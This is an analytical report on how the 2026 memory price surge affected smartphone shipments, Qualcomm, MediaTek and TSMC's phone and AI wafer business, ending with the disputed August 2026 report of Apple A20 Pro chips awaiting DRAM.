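As a share of the phone's price, the cost increase is therefore roughly twice as large for a cheap phone as for a flagship. That supports Wei's premise, though the gap is fairly narrow because a flagship may have 16 gigabytes of DRAM and a cheap phone 6.

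The gap narrows further, or disappears, in retail prices. Counterpoint Research's *Memory Price Surge Triggers Shifts in Smartphone BOM Structure* (2026) forecast in March that prices would rise by about $30 for low-end phones and by $150–200 for some flagships. That is a 20% increase on a $150 phone and 15–20% on a $1,000 phone. For the $800 phone, Counterpoint thought the increase could be 25% or more. These estimates came before phone memory prices rose by another 80% in the second quarter, so actual increases may have been larger.

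Makers of cheap phones can't pass on the whole cost increase, because their customers would stop buying. In the example, the parts cost $49–63 more but the price rises by only $30, and a $150 phone earns too little to cover the difference. Makers of flagships have more profit to give up. Counterpoint expected flagship margins to end up only slightly below those of 2025, even after price increases.

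Percentage price increases aren't much smaller for expensive phones, so if their buyers are less sensitive to memory prices, they must be more willing to pay. According to Popal and colleagues, one reason is that interest-free financing is common in rich markets such as the US and Britain. Spread over 24 months, an extra $200 is about $8 a month. They expected shipments to fall by more than 20% in 2026 in emerging markets, where fewer people buy phones this way.

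Buyers of expensive phones still notice the price. Samsung charged 10% more for its Galaxy S26 than for the previous model, and Counterpoint thought the phone would probably sell worse as a result. Counterpoint also expected the premium phone market to grow only slightly in 2026, and only if makers accepted lower margins and offered real improvements.

### How phone makers respond

Phone makers can respond to expensive memory in several ways, which affect TSMC differently. The obvious one is to raise prices, but a maker that does this sells fewer phones and needs fewer processors. In December, IDC expected every major brand to raise prices by 10–30%, as Gangwar reported.

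A phone maker can also put less memory in the phone. *IDC Forecasts 11.3% Drop in Global PC Shipments for 2026* gives the example of a phone that had 12 gigabytes of DRAM and 256 gigabytes of storage a year earlier and now has 8 and 128 at the same price. This is the best outcome for a foundry, because the phone still needs as many processors as before.

Saving on other parts is worse for TSMC, since the processor is one of the most expensive. Counterpoint Research found in July that good processors and cameras were becoming less common in mid-priced phones. Makers of cheap phones were also switching to older budget SoCs (systems-on-chip, the main processors in phones), according to its *Smartphone OEMs Migrating to Older Budget SoCs* (2026). TSMC can lose revenue this way even if the number of phones stays the same.

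Finally, a maker can stop selling a model, which has happened mostly among the cheapest phones. Makers sold 173 million phones under $100 in 2025, but Popal and colleagues reported that shipments of these phones fell by almost 60% in the second quarter of 2026.

When memory is scarce as well as expensive, phone makers have another reason to favor flagships. A $150 phone with 6 gigabytes of DRAM brings in $25 of revenue per gigabyte, and an $800 phone with 16 gigabytes brings in $50. A company that can't get enough DRAM for all its models will earn more by putting it in the expensive ones. Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon, expected phone makers to do this, as they had during the pandemic.

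Expensive phones may have sold well because makers built fewer cheap ones, so strong sales don't prove that buyers of expensive phones don't mind the price. The result for TSMC is the same as long as flagships sell. But if makers did build fewer cheap phones, TSMC is protected only while they have enough memory for their flagships.

### Forecasts and the disappearing cheap phone

Wei assumed very minimal growth in the number of phones in 2026. A month before the call, Counterpoint was already forecasting a 2.1% fall, according to ICTbusiness' *Counterpoint Revised Down Its 2026 Smartphone Forecasts*. IDC's forecast had worsened to a 16.7% fall by August but improved to a 14% fall in December. A 14% fall would bring shipments to 1.09 billion, about 177 million fewer than in 2025, according to the IDC figures in 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026).

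Forecasts for shipments of phone processors (SoCs) steadily worsened. On 28 January, two weeks after Wei's answer, Counterpoint expected a 7% fall, according to jetstream.blog's *2026 Smartphone Market Forecast* (2026). In April, Counterpoint changed its forecast to a 10% fall. In July, Counterpoint Research's *Global Smartphone SoC Shipments Fall 15% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) forecast a 14% fall for the year, with processors for entry-level phones down more than 30%. The fall of nearly 20% that Wang reported in November is the most pessimistic of these figures.

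Inventories may explain part of the difference between phones and processors. A phone maker that expects to sell less can use up the phones and chips it has before buying more, so for a few quarters its processor orders fall faster than its sales. Orders should recover somewhat once the stocks are gone.

Phone makers were less pessimistic in July, when they said the fall in shipments might shrink to a single-digit percentage, according to *Memory price surge may soften 2026 smartphone shipment declines* (Wang, 2026). IDC's December revision moved in the same direction, but much less. None of these forecasts supports Wei's assumption of growth.

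The forecasts do support Wei on which phones people would stop buying. IDC counted 533 million phones under $200 in 2025 and expects about 180 million in 2027. Its previous forecast for 2027 was 285 million, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). IDC expects the whole market to shrink by about 314 million phones from 2025 to 2027, less than the drop of 353 million in phones under $200. The number of phones at $200 and above would therefore rise from about 734 million to 773 million.

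Price increases make the upper part of the market look healthier than it is. When a $190 phone rises to $230, it moves from the under-$200 group to the one above, although the phone and its processor are the same. IDC's figures don't show how many phones changed group only because their prices rose. The figures are good evidence that $150 phones are disappearing, but weaker evidence that demand for $800 phones is growing.

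Shipments by brand show a similar pattern. TechInsights' *Preliminary Q1 2026 Smartphone Shipments* (2026) estimated that Apple shipped 9% more phones in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while Transsion and Realme, which sell many cheap phones, shipped 15.8% and 13.5% fewer. TechInsights attributed the declines to these brands' low prices and their reliance on the open market for DRAM. Brands that sell expensive phones often also have better supply contracts, so the comparison can't separate the effect of phone prices from that of supply contracts.

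In December, IDC forecast that Android shipments would fall 21.4% in 2026. In August, it expected iPhone shipments to fall by only 1.3%. Android phones include expensive Samsung and Xiaomi models as well as the cheapest phones, and they use most of the phone processors that Qualcomm and MediaTek sell.

### Qualcomm

Qualcomm designs the Snapdragon processors in many Android phones. Its sales are a good test of Wei's argument because its chips go into expensive phones, but it depends on brands that are less able than Apple to secure memory.

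On 4 February, less than three weeks after TSMC's call, Qualcomm (2026) reported record phone-chip revenue of $7.8 billion for the last quarter of 2025. It forecast only about $6 billion for the first quarter of 2026, roughly 13% less than a year earlier. Several phone makers, especially in China, had cut their production plans and chip orders. Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon, said the weakness was "100% related to memory".

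Wei had told analysts that TSMC's customers had not changed their behavior. That could have been true on 15 January even though Qualcomm's customers were about to cut their orders or had already done so. Phone makers order from Qualcomm, which orders from TSMC, so a cut takes time to reach TSMC and may not reach it in full.

Amon also disagreed with Wei about the main problem. Wei spoke only of buyers' sensitivity to price. Amon said premium phones had proved more resilient to price increases in the past, but that availability mattered more than price. He said demand was strong and phone makers were adjusting production to the memory they had. If Amon was right, buyers' willingness to pay higher prices would not have been enough to protect TSMC.

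At first Amon hoped that premium phones would need as many good processors as before. When JPMorgan's Samik Chatterjee asked in February whether makers of expensive phones would choose cheaper chips to save money, Amon answered that the premium market was still expanding. By July, some makers were choosing less expensive premium chips or using the previous generation, according to Qualcomm's chief financial officer, Akash Palkhiwala (Qualcomm, 2026).

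This is the clearest evidence against a simple version of Wei's argument. An older premium processor may be made on an older node, for which TSMC charges less, so a phone that uses one can count as a flagship in the sales statistics and still bring TSMC less revenue than the model before it.

Qualcomm's phone-chip revenue fell to $5.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, it was 26% lower than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Qualcomm Handset Revenue Falls 26% in Fiscal Fourth Quarter* (2026). The memory shortage doesn't explain the whole decline. Qualcomm was also losing Apple as a buyer of its modem chips, and Samsung used its own processors in some Galaxy S26 phones after using only Qualcomm's in the S25.

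Qualcomm's forecast for Android is more useful because it leaves Apple out. Palkhiwala said in July that Qualcomm expected the phone market to shrink by a low-teens percentage in 2027, with much of the decline in cheaper phones, and its own Android revenue to fall by 20%. Qualcomm thus expected its revenue to fall more than the number of phones, though it should fall less if expensive phones protected it. The comparison is a little unfair because the whole market includes iPhones, but IDC forecasts a 15.8% fall in 2027 for Android phones alone, which is still smaller than 20%. Qualcomm therefore does not seem to expect much protection from its better chips.

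The calls contain no sign that Qualcomm cut its wafer orders. In February, Palkhiwala said advanced nodes were short of capacity but was confident of getting enough wafers. In July, Amon said the whole industry was running at full capacity and that every company using the newest nodes wanted more. He also called inventory a strategic advantage during a shortage. Qualcomm therefore had a reason to keep buying wafers even when it was selling fewer phone chips, and it could use some of its capacity for other products, such as its car chips, which were selling better than ever.

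Qualcomm expected Chinese demand to recover from its second-quarter low. Palkhiwala said Chinese phone brands had been drawing on their inventories and could not reduce them much further, so their purchases would rise to match their sales. This would help TSMC too, but it would still get fewer orders than before the shortage because the phone market would be smaller.

### MediaTek

MediaTek, a Taiwanese designer of phone processors, sells more of them than Qualcomm and depends more on cheap phones. In January, Counterpoint forecast that MediaTek would account for roughly 34% of all phone processors in 2026, the largest share of any company, according to Particle.news' *2026 Smartphone SoC Shipments Seen Down 7%*.

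MediaTek's and Qualcomm's shipments each fell by more than 25% in the first half of the year. Counterpoint attributed Qualcomm's decline to the loss of part of Samsung's flagship business and weak sales of the Xiaomi 17, and MediaTek's to the memory shortage, which hurt its business in processors for low-end and entry-level 5G phones.

MediaTek also sells many 4G processors that work only with older types of DRAM. As memory makers moved to newer products, phone brands found it harder to get the memory these processors needed. Some switched to 4G chips from UNISOC, a Chinese competitor, to save money. TSMC loses revenue from these switches only if UNISOC has the replacement chips made elsewhere or pays TSMC less for them.

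MediaTek did better with expensive phones. On Qualcomm's February call, Tim Arcuri of UBS said MediaTek had told investors it was still gaining share at the high end. Counterpoint reported in July that MediaTek's premium 9500 series was selling well to brands such as vivo and OPPO. A MediaTek flagship processor brings TSMC much more revenue than one for a $100 phone, so a 25% fall in MediaTek's shipments probably meant a smaller fall in its spending on wafers.

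Qualcomm and MediaTek make Wei's premise about high-end customers hard to defend. MediaTek is a high-end customer, but it also supplied chips for the cheap phones that disappeared. Qualcomm fits Wei's description better but still expected its Android revenue to fall by a fifth in 2027.

### Fewer phones and TSMC's revenue

TSMC's smartphone revenue of $35.7 billion in 2025 comes to about $28 for every phone shipped worldwide. Expensive phones bring in more because their processors are larger and made on newer nodes. The amounts per phone below are assumptions that average $28. The share of phones under $200 comes from IDC, and the number of expensive phones is chosen to fit Counterpoint's January forecast that nearly one in three phones sold in 2026 would be premium models.

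| Type of phone | Phones in 2025 | TSMC revenue per phone | Phones in 2026 | Revenue in 2025 | Revenue in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $200 | 42 | $7 | 29.4 (−30%) | $294 | $206 |
| Middle | 33 | $20 | 31.4 (−5%) | $660 | $627 |
| Expensive | 25 | $75 | 25 (no change) | $1,875 | $1,875 |
| Total | 100 | $28 on average | 85.8 (−14%) | $2,829 | $2,708 (−4%) |

In this example, a 14% fall in the number of phones reduces TSMC's smartphone revenue by only 4%, because most of the lost phones brought TSMC little revenue. A 4% drop from 2025 smartphone revenue would be about $1.5 billion, or roughly 1% of TSMC's total revenue that year. Revenue per phone would have to rise 4.5% to offset the loss. It rose by about 11% in 2025, and Qualcomm said in July that it was paying more for wafers, so TSMC's smartphone revenue could have grown despite the lost phones.

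TSMC's loss stays small only if shipments of expensive phones do not fall much. If those shipments also fell by 10%, perhaps because a brand could not get enough DRAM, total phone shipments would fall by 17% instead of 14%, but TSMC's smartphone revenue would fall by 11% instead of 4%.

TSMC's smartphone revenue also depends on the processors in those phones. If sales match the table, but makers of mid-priced and expensive phones save money with older or simpler chips and TSMC earns 10% less from each phone, its smartphone revenue falls by about $4.7 billion. That is a 13% drop, almost as large as the percentage drop in the number of phones sold. The chip choices that Qualcomm described in July could therefore matter more to TSMC than the disappearance of the $100 phone.

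The loss also depends on the assumed revenue per phone. If cheap phones brought in $15 each, mid-priced ones $25 and expensive ones $55, the average would remain $28, but the loss in the original example would double to 8%. That is still well below the 14% fall in the number of phones.

The value of the phone market is a poor substitute for this calculation. IDC's December forecast of 14% fewer phones at a 28.7% higher average price implies that worldwide spending on phones would rise about 11% in 2026. But part of the higher average comes from cheap models disappearing, and much of the extra money goes to memory makers. Counterpoint's January forecast for processors was closer to TSMC's business. Counterpoint expected processor revenue to grow by a double-digit percentage even as shipments fell 7%, because phones were moving to more valuable chips. Qualcomm's results show that not every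 chip designer had this growth.

TSMC's loss also depends on which production lines the missing orders free up. AI customers are waiting for the advanced nodes used for flagship processors. But most processors for cheap phones use older nodes, which are little use for the newest AI chips, so TSMC would need other customers for those lines, such as makers of car or networking chips. If Amon was right in July that the whole industry was running at full utilization, TSMC had found such customers.

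## Apple's orders and AI orders in the same factories

TSMC makes Apple's phone processors and Nvidia's AI chips with the same generations of technology, and in 2026 it could not make enough to meet demand. Because capacity is short, an AI customer may take the wafers if a phone maker orders fewer chips. This gives TSMC a second protection against weak phone sales, one that does not depend on how much people will pay for a flagship.

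### Why phone chips and AI chips compete

A production line can process wafers with Apple's masks one day and Nvidia's the next, as long as both designs use the same node. Masks are plates that carry a chip's design, which light copies onto the wafer. TSMC offers its 5-, 4-, 3- and 2-nanometer families for both premium phones and HPC.

AI chips are larger than phone processors, so far fewer fit on a wafer. Suppose a wafer holds 500 working phone processors or 50 working AI chips. Ten million phone processors would then need 20,000 wafers, which could instead make a million AI chips. An AI company that is short of chips would therefore welcome even a modest cut in flagship phone production.

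### The two largest customers

TSMC's annual report lists every customer that accounts for at least 10% of revenue, but it withholds their names.

| Customer | 2024, NT$ billion | 2025, NT$ billion | Growth | Share in 2024 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer A | 352.3 | 727.0 | 106% | 12% | 19% |
| Customer B | 624.3 | 645.2 | 3% | 22% | 17% |
| All others | 1,917.7 | 2,436.9 | 27% | 66% | 64% |

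Customer A is probably Nvidia and Customer B Apple, but this is an inference. *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026) names both companies as TSMC customers without linking them to these figures. The best evidence is growth: Customer A's spending rose by NT$375 billion, more than three times the growth of TSMC's whole phone business, so most of the increase must have come from other chips. The amounts are less helpful, because Bajarin's projection for Apple implies that it spent about $22.5 billion in 2025, which falls between Customer B's $20.7 billion and Customer A's $23.4 billion.

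If Customer B is Apple, most of the growth in TSMC's phone revenue in 2025 came from other companies. Phone revenue rose by NT$106 billion and Customer B's total spending by only NT$21 billion, so other phone customers must have contributed at least NT$85 billion of the growth, unless Apple cut its purchases of Mac and iPad processors. Those other customers include Qualcomm and MediaTek, whose phone-chip shipments fell steeply in 2026. Apple was the safest of TSMC's phone customers during the memory shortage.

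TSMC's two largest customers together accounted for 36% of its revenue in 2025, up slightly from 34% in 2024. But on the July 2026 earnings call, Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research said he thought TSMC's five largest customers mattered more to it than ever before. Wei replied that this was not a concern, and that many new companies were entering the AI industry (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

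Adding new customers doesn't necessarily spread TSMC's risk. According to the annual report, serving a wide range of end markets smooths out demand and helps keep the factories full. Ten AI chip designers that all sell to the same few cloud companies provide much less of that protection than a phone company and a car company do.

### Apple's yearly orders

Apple's largest orders follow its autumn launches. Apple has often been the first big customer for a new node. TSMC's 5-nanometer node first reached the market in iPhone processors in 2020, as did its 3-nanometer node in 2023.

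Phone processors suit a new node because they are small. Early production has more defects, and a single defect can ruin a chip. If defects fall at random, the chance that a chip has none is e<sup>−AD</sup>, where A is its area in square centimeters and D is the average number of defects per square centimeter. The defect rates below are illustrative.

| Defects per square centimeter | Working phone processors (1 cm²) | Working AI chips (8 cm²) |
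|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (new node) | 82% | 20% |
| 0.05 (mature node) | 95% | 67% |

Designers of large chips include spare circuits to limit the damage from defects, so their real yields are better than defect rates alone would suggest. Even so, a phone company can start using a node earlier, when a maker of very large chips would still lose much of each wafer.

TSMC also benefits from an early customer that reliably orders tens of millions of chips in a new node's first year, because those orders help pay for the period when the node earns less. The 3-nanometer node entered volume production in late 2022, but according to TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its gross margin would not reach the company average until the second half of 2026. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributed a fall in TSMC's gross margin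 in the third quarter of that year to rising shipments of chips from the next node, 2-nanometer.

The 2-nanometer node's share of TSMC's wafer revenue rose from 3% in the second quarter of 2026 to 8% in the third, when TSMC normally ships processors for autumn phones. That timing is consistent with Apple's orders, but Wei attributed demand for the node to both phone and AI customers, so Apple's part in the increase is again an inference.

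AI customers now keep a node busy long after the first phone chips are made on it. In January, Sunny Lin of UBS noted that revenue from a new node used to peak in its second or third year but now stays high into its fourth or fifth. Wei explained that second and third waves of customers keep arriving. TSMC used to stop adding capacity to a node once it reached the planned amount. In April it broke with this practice by announcing three new 3-nanometer factories, and Wei gave AI and other HPC chips as the reason.

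TSMC starts working with a customer at least two to three years before production. In July, Wei said the whole process, from developing the technology to making chips in large numbers, takes more than five years. Apple must therefore have chosen the node for its 2026 processors long before memory ran short. It could still change how many wafers it ordered, but it could not easily switch to another node or foundry.

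### AI orders

AI accelerators accounted for a "high-teens" percentage of TSMC's revenue in 2025, or about $21–23 billion. In January, TSMC expected this revenue to grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage a year from 2024 to 2029, reaching nine or ten times its 2024 level. It expected total revenue to grow by nearly 25% a year, roughly tripling over the same period. In July, Wei said AI growth would be stronger than the January forecast but gave no new figure, because the number kept rising.

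Chip designers place the AI orders, but the money comes mainly from cloud companies, some of which ask TSMC for capacity themselves. AI orders depend on how much a small group of companies spends on data centers and how much of that is left after paying for memory. In July, Chan of Morgan Stanley mentioned the cost of memory when he asked how much AI spending would reach TSMC. Wei answered that AI demand was getting "stronger and stronger and stronger" but did not address memory.

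### "Steady" phones and "volatile" AI

TSMC's revenue only partly supports describing Apple's orders as steady and AI orders as volatile. TSMC used neither word for its customers on the January call. The closest anyone came was Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan, who asked Wei about concerns over an AI bubble.

Customer B's 3% growth in 2025 fits the description "steady", but that is only one year, and the customer may not be Apple. TSMC's phone business as a whole has not been steady, since it shrank in 2023 and then grew by almost 25%. Phone revenue also swings within each year, but TSMC knows roughly when the swings will come and can plan for them.

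HPC revenue has varied more from year to year, but it was flat at worst, in 2023, and has grown very fast since. HPC also includes PC and console chips, so AI chip revenue may have grown even in 2023. The risk with AI orders is that they have never been through a downturn at anything like their present size. Asked in January whether the chip industry could have three to five good years in a row, Wei said, "I do not know." In July, he expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but was "not very sure" whether there would be a dip before then.

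### How TSMC estimates demand

A new factory takes two to three years to build, so TSMC has to decide how big to make it before customers place firm orders. TSMC estimates demand in two ways. A top-down estimate starts with the end market, for example how many phones or servers people will buy and how much silicon each will contain. A bottom-up estimate adds up what individual customers say they will need.

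In July, Wei described a weakness of the second method. He believed that every customer told him the truth, but said "you put all the truth together, it's not a truth", because customers are all very aggressive. If three chip designers each sincerely expect to win half of the same market, together they are planning for one and a half times its size.

Wei was talking about AI, but the same problem affects the healthy phone forecasts he cited in January. Each phone maker may honestly expect to get the DRAM it needs, but if DRAM is short, they can't all be right, and their combined processor forecast will be too high. TSMC would need its own estimate of the memory supply to correct for this, and Wei did not mention one.

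He described his checks for AI in detail. In January, he had asked cloud companies whether they would have enough electricity. One told him it had started planning its power supply five or six years earlier, and that the bottleneck was silicon from TSMC. TSMC also looked at the supply of turbines, server racks and cooling systems. By July, it was tracking individual data centers to make sure its chips would not end up in storage. It described no such check for phones, although Apple's chips were waiting for memory, according to a report in August.

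### A bigger budget and little new output

TSMC raised its spending plans during 2026 as AI demand grew. 张 (2026) reported in *台积电法说会* that TSMC kept the July budget unchanged in October.

| Month in 2026 | Capital budget for 2026 | TSMC's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| January | $52–56 billion | Customers' future growth, especially in AI |
| April | Toward the high end of $52–56 billion | Strong demand for AI and other HPC chips |
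| July | $60–64 billion | More demand, and higher equipment prices |
| October | $60–64 billion | No change |

From January to July, the midpoint of TSMC's budget rose by 15%. Equipment also became more expensive, so capacity will grow by less than that. About 70–80% of the budget goes to advanced nodes, and 10–20% to packaging, testing, masks and other items.

Wei had said in January that this spending would add almost nothing to output in 2026. He hoped the gap between supply and demand would narrow in 2028 and 2029. TSMC planned for the three 3-nanometer factories announced in April to start production in the first half of 2027 in Taiwan, the second half of 2027 in Arizona and 2028 in Japan. According to 张, in October it added another factory in Taiwan, which would start production in the first half of 2028.

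TSMC's wafer plans also leave little spare capacity in 2026. At the midpoints of its planned ranges, it would ship about 10% more wafers and use about 94% of its capacity, up from 86% in 2025. Revenue per wafer would have to rise by about 18% to meet its January forecast of 30% revenue growth, through newer nodes, higher prices or more packaging. These totals include old lines that TSMC is closing, so its advanced capacity may grow even when the total does not.

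TSMC can get more output from its existing factories by raising their productivity and moving capacity between nodes. It converts 5-nanometer equipment to 3-nanometer production and uses its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometer lines to support one another. According to the later figures in 박, the 3-nanometer share of wafer revenue rose from 28% to 33% between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, while the 5-nanometer share fell from 35% to 28%. Conversion is probably one reason, although prices and demand also affect these shares.

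Each line conversion reduces TSMC's 5-nanometer capacity. This could cause a problem if phone makers try to save money by using older premium processors, because they would then want more wafers from nodes where TSMC is cutting capacity.

### Who gets the wafers

In April, Wei said that TSMC did not "pick-and-choose or play favorites" among customers, even though capacity was tight. He did not explain how TSMC divides its capacity when customers want more than it can supply. It could cut every request by the same percentage or give priority to customers that committed early, and it could call either method fair.

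Wei said in July that TSMC would not suddenly raise its prices four- or fivefold, because its customers could not survive that. Memory makers had raised theirs by about that much in a year. A phone maker is therefore in a better position at TSMC than in the DRAM market, because an AI company can't take its wafers just by offering more money.

That does not guarantee Apple all the wafers it wants. In January, TSMC was already struggling to supply makers of high-end phones. Apple is the most obvious of these, so it probably had to compete for capacity too.

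A customer that can't get enough wafers has a reason to look for another foundry. Chan said in January that the US president had mentioned Nvidia and Apple as possible partners for Intel's foundry business. Asked whether TSMC could lose orders, Wei answered that a customer needs two to three years to design a product for a new technology and another one to two years to increase production. By that estimate, an Apple chip that moved to Intel in early 2026 would reach large volumes between 2029 and 2031. In July, Chan said that several US companies were talking to TSMC's competitors, and Wei replied that choosing a foundry was not like buying milk from 7-Eleven. Neither Chan nor Wei confirmed that Apple had ordered anything from Intel.

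In April, Hariharan asked about Tesla, which had signed deals with Samsung, and suggested that tight capacity was the main reason some customers had gone elsewhere. Wei replied that Tesla was still a customer and that new factories take years. 张 reported that by October TSMC was discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, the chip factory Elon Musk plans to build. The capacity shortage protects TSMC when a phone maker orders less, but it also encourages customers to find a second supplier.

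### Reusing the wafers that phone makers give up

An AI company that already has a chip in production on the same node can take over a phone maker's canceled wafers almost at once, because the chip's design and masks are ready.

There were probably enough such customers in 2026. In July, Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank said analysts assumed that demand for 3-nanometer and newer chips was 30–50% above what TSMC could supply. Wei gave no figure but called the gap "very big". If phone makers used 30% of this capacity and gave up a fifth of it, they would free 6%, far less than the unmet demand even at the low end of the analysts' range.

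Selling the freed capacity to AI customers would offset part of TSMC's loss from weak phone sales. A 10% fall from 2025 phone revenue would cost TSMC $3.6 billion. If 70% of the lost orders were on nodes that AI customers want, and those customers took 80% of the freed wafers at similar prices, TSMC would recover $2.0 billion. The remaining loss would be about 1.3% of its total 2025 revenue instead of 2.9%. The 70% and 80% figures are assumptions, but the loss shrinks quickly when most of the canceled wafers are on advanced nodes.

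TSMC is less well protected on the older nodes that cheap phones use. Wei said in July that demand for these nodes was not very strong outside areas such as power management chips and image sensors. AI data centers need many power management chips, so TSMC could use some of the lines to make those, but Wei's description suggests it may not easily replace all the lost orders.

TSMC may be least protected against a drop in phone orders on its newest node, 2-nanometer, where it depends most on early phone customers. TSMC said it could shift capacity among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometer nodes, but it did not include the 2-nanometer node, which uses a new type of transistor. An AI company can't move a 3-nanometer design to a 2-nanometer line without redesigning it. If Apple had suddenly cut its 2-nanometer orders in 2026, fewer customers would have been ready to replace it than on the 3-nanometer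 node.

If Apple cuts an order before production starts, TSMC can give its place on the line to another customer, but it can't turn a finished phone processor into an AI chip. AI wafers also need advanced packaging, and according to Wei, a shortage of it in July limited his customers' growth.

While the AI boom lasts, AI orders can offset TSMC's lost phone orders, because the data centers that take memory away from phones also need AI chips, which TSMC can make on the freed production lines. If cloud companies cut their spending, memory should become cheaper and phone sales should recover, but not quickly enough to replace the lost AI revenue. At 2025 levels, a 20% fall in HPC revenue would cost TSMC about 12% of its total revenue, and phone revenue would have to rise by about 40% to make up for it. The shortfall could also come just as the factories that TSMC began building in 2026 start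 production.

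## The Apple chips reported waiting for memory in August 2026

In August 2026, a journalist in Taipei reported that TSMC was holding about $1 billion of Apple's newest phone processors because the DRAM to be packaged with them had not arrived. Neither Apple nor TSMC confirmed the report, and a well-known Apple analyst disputed it within a week. If the report was true, the memory shortage had interrupted TSMC's own work on chips for Apple, whose customers could easily afford a more expensive phone.

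### Tim Culpan's report

The journalist was Tim Culpan, a columnist and former Bloomberg reporter, according to MacRumors' *Tim Culpan Articles*. *Apple is Scrambling for DRAM Weeks Ahead of Ultra, iPhone 18 Launch*, from his newsletter Culpium, cited unnamed sources who said Apple and its assemblers were rushing to get DRAM for the autumn iPhones. Apple bought most of it from Micron and the rest from SK hynix and Samsung.

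9to5Mac's *DRAM shortage reportedly delaying iPhone 18 Pro production, Apple concerned about supply* quoted the main claim from the subscriber-only section. Culpan's sources said TSMC was making the A20 Pro, Apple's first 2-nanometer processor, in good volume and with good yields, but that wafers were "piling up waiting for DRAM". Culpan valued them at around $1 billion. MacRumors' *Apple Scrambling to Secure Memory Ahead of iPhone 18 Pro Launch* (2026) described that figure as his own estimate, so it is less certain than the claim that some wafers were waiting.

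Culpan did not predict a late launch. MacRumors reported that Apple and its assemblers still expected to meet initial demand, but that the sources worried shops would soon run out and online buyers would face long waits. Late processors would also leave Foxconn and BYD, which put together most iPhones, less time for assembly.

Many technology sites repeated the story, but they relied on Culpan and so added little independent evidence. Neither MacRumors nor TechRadar's *TSMC reportedly has $1 billion of Apple chips awaiting delivery of DRAM* included a response from Apple, TSMC or a memory maker. TechRadar added that Apple had reportedly approached the Chinese memory maker CXMT, apparently in search of lower prices, but had failed to reach a deal.

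### Why the A20 Pro needs its memory earlier

For about a decade, TSMC packaged iPhone processors with a method called Integrated Fan-Out (InFO). TSMC made the processors on a wafer and cut them apart, and the DRAM was added on top in a later assembly step. If the DRAM was late, TSMC could keep making processors, which then waited for memory further along the supply chain.

The A20 Pro uses a newer packaging method, the Wafer-Level Multi-Chip Module (WMCM). PhoneArena's *iPhone 18 Pro's ambitious A20 Pro chip is now causing problems* describes it as an extension of CoWoS, which TSMC uses for AI accelerators. The DRAM sits beside the processor, and a thin layer of wiring connects them. According to Wccftech's *Apple A20 Chip Likely To Miss Out On New WMCM Packaging Tech*, this layout reduces the delay in fetching data and helps the package shed heat. Apple reportedly wanted the faster memory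 for AI features that run on the phone.

TSMC joins the processor and the DRAM at the wafer level, before the package is finished, so it needs the DRAM much earlier than it did with InFO. It can still make and store processors without the DRAM, but it can't finish the packages and send them to the assemblers. The reported $1 billion of wafers would be a stockpile of such processors, contrary to TechRadar's conclusion that Apple could no longer stockpile processors and add the memory later.

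This exposes TSMC more directly to the memory shortage. With the older package, TSMC's main risk was that a phone maker short of DRAM would order fewer processors, but with WMCM, late DRAM can also delay the delivery of processors TSMC has already made.

Apple may have limited this risk on its cheaper models. Wccftech reported a rumor that the standard A20 would keep the older package because DRAM had become scarce and expensive.

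### Ming-Chi Kuo's objections

On 10 August, Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst at TF International Securities who follows Apple's suppliers, disputed the report. Kuo agreed that memory was short but said that Apple plans its processor production at least three months ahead, based on the memory it expects to have. iPhone in Canada's *Ming-Chi Kuo Refutes Claims of Massive Apple Chip Bottleneck* (2026) explained that Apple would gain nothing by paying TSMC to make and store processors it couldn't finish.

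That is a good reason to doubt that Apple deliberately built up a large stock, but a weaker reason to doubt that any wafers were waiting, because wafers ordered to match expected memory would still have to wait if the memory came late. Kuo also argued that two companies so good at managing their supply chains were unlikely to make such a mistake, but Apple had already told investors that its supply chain had little flexibility. Kuo's information came from unnamed "industry checks", so it was no easier for readers to verify than Culpan's.

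Kuo's and Culpan's accounts are also closer than the headlines made them seem. In the passage quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Cutting Back 2026 Hardware Shipments Due to Memory Shortage* (2026), Kuo denied that TSMC had first built up $1 billion of unfinished chips and then had to wait for memory. A smaller stock of chips that waited a few weeks for memory would fit what Kuo said and most of what Culpan's sources said.

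Part of the dispute was about TSMC's inventory. Culpan had pointed to TSMC's second-quarter results, in which inventory rose from 80 to 87 days. This figure measures how long the inventory would last at the current rate of sales, with both valued at production cost. TSMC attributed the rise primarily to rapidly increasing production on its 2-nanometer node and did not mention memory. Wafers spend months in a factory before TSMC can sell the chips, so increasing production adds unfinished wafers to inventory even when every other part arrives on time.

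According to the technology site tbreak, Kuo made the same point and noted that inventory days had also risen when TSMC introduced its 5- and 3-nanometer nodes. The inventory figure covers raw materials, spare parts and finished chips as well as unfinished wafers. Apple also shares the 2-nanometer node with AMD, MediaTek and Qualcomm, which were increasing their production there too.

The size of the increase also gives Culpan's report little support. TSMC's gross margin was 67.7% on revenue of $40.2 billion, so its production costs were about $13 billion, or $143 million a day. Seven more days of inventory come to about $1.0 billion. This matches Culpan's figure only if Apple's waiting wafers made up the whole increase and Culpan valued them at cost. If $1 billion was the price Apple would pay, the wafers would add only about $320 million to inventory at TSMC's average margin, or a little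 over two days. A new node earns less at first, so its wafers would add somewhat more. The inventory figure also dates from the end of June, five weeks before the report, so it doesn't cover July.

### Delayed sales and lost sales

Smartphones brought in 22% of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter, or about $8.8 billion. The reported $1 billion stock of Apple chips would equal 11% of that and 2.5% of TSMC's total revenue for the quarter. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that Apple's chips brought TSMC $23.5 billion in 2025, so $1 billion is about two weeks of Apple's spending at that rate.

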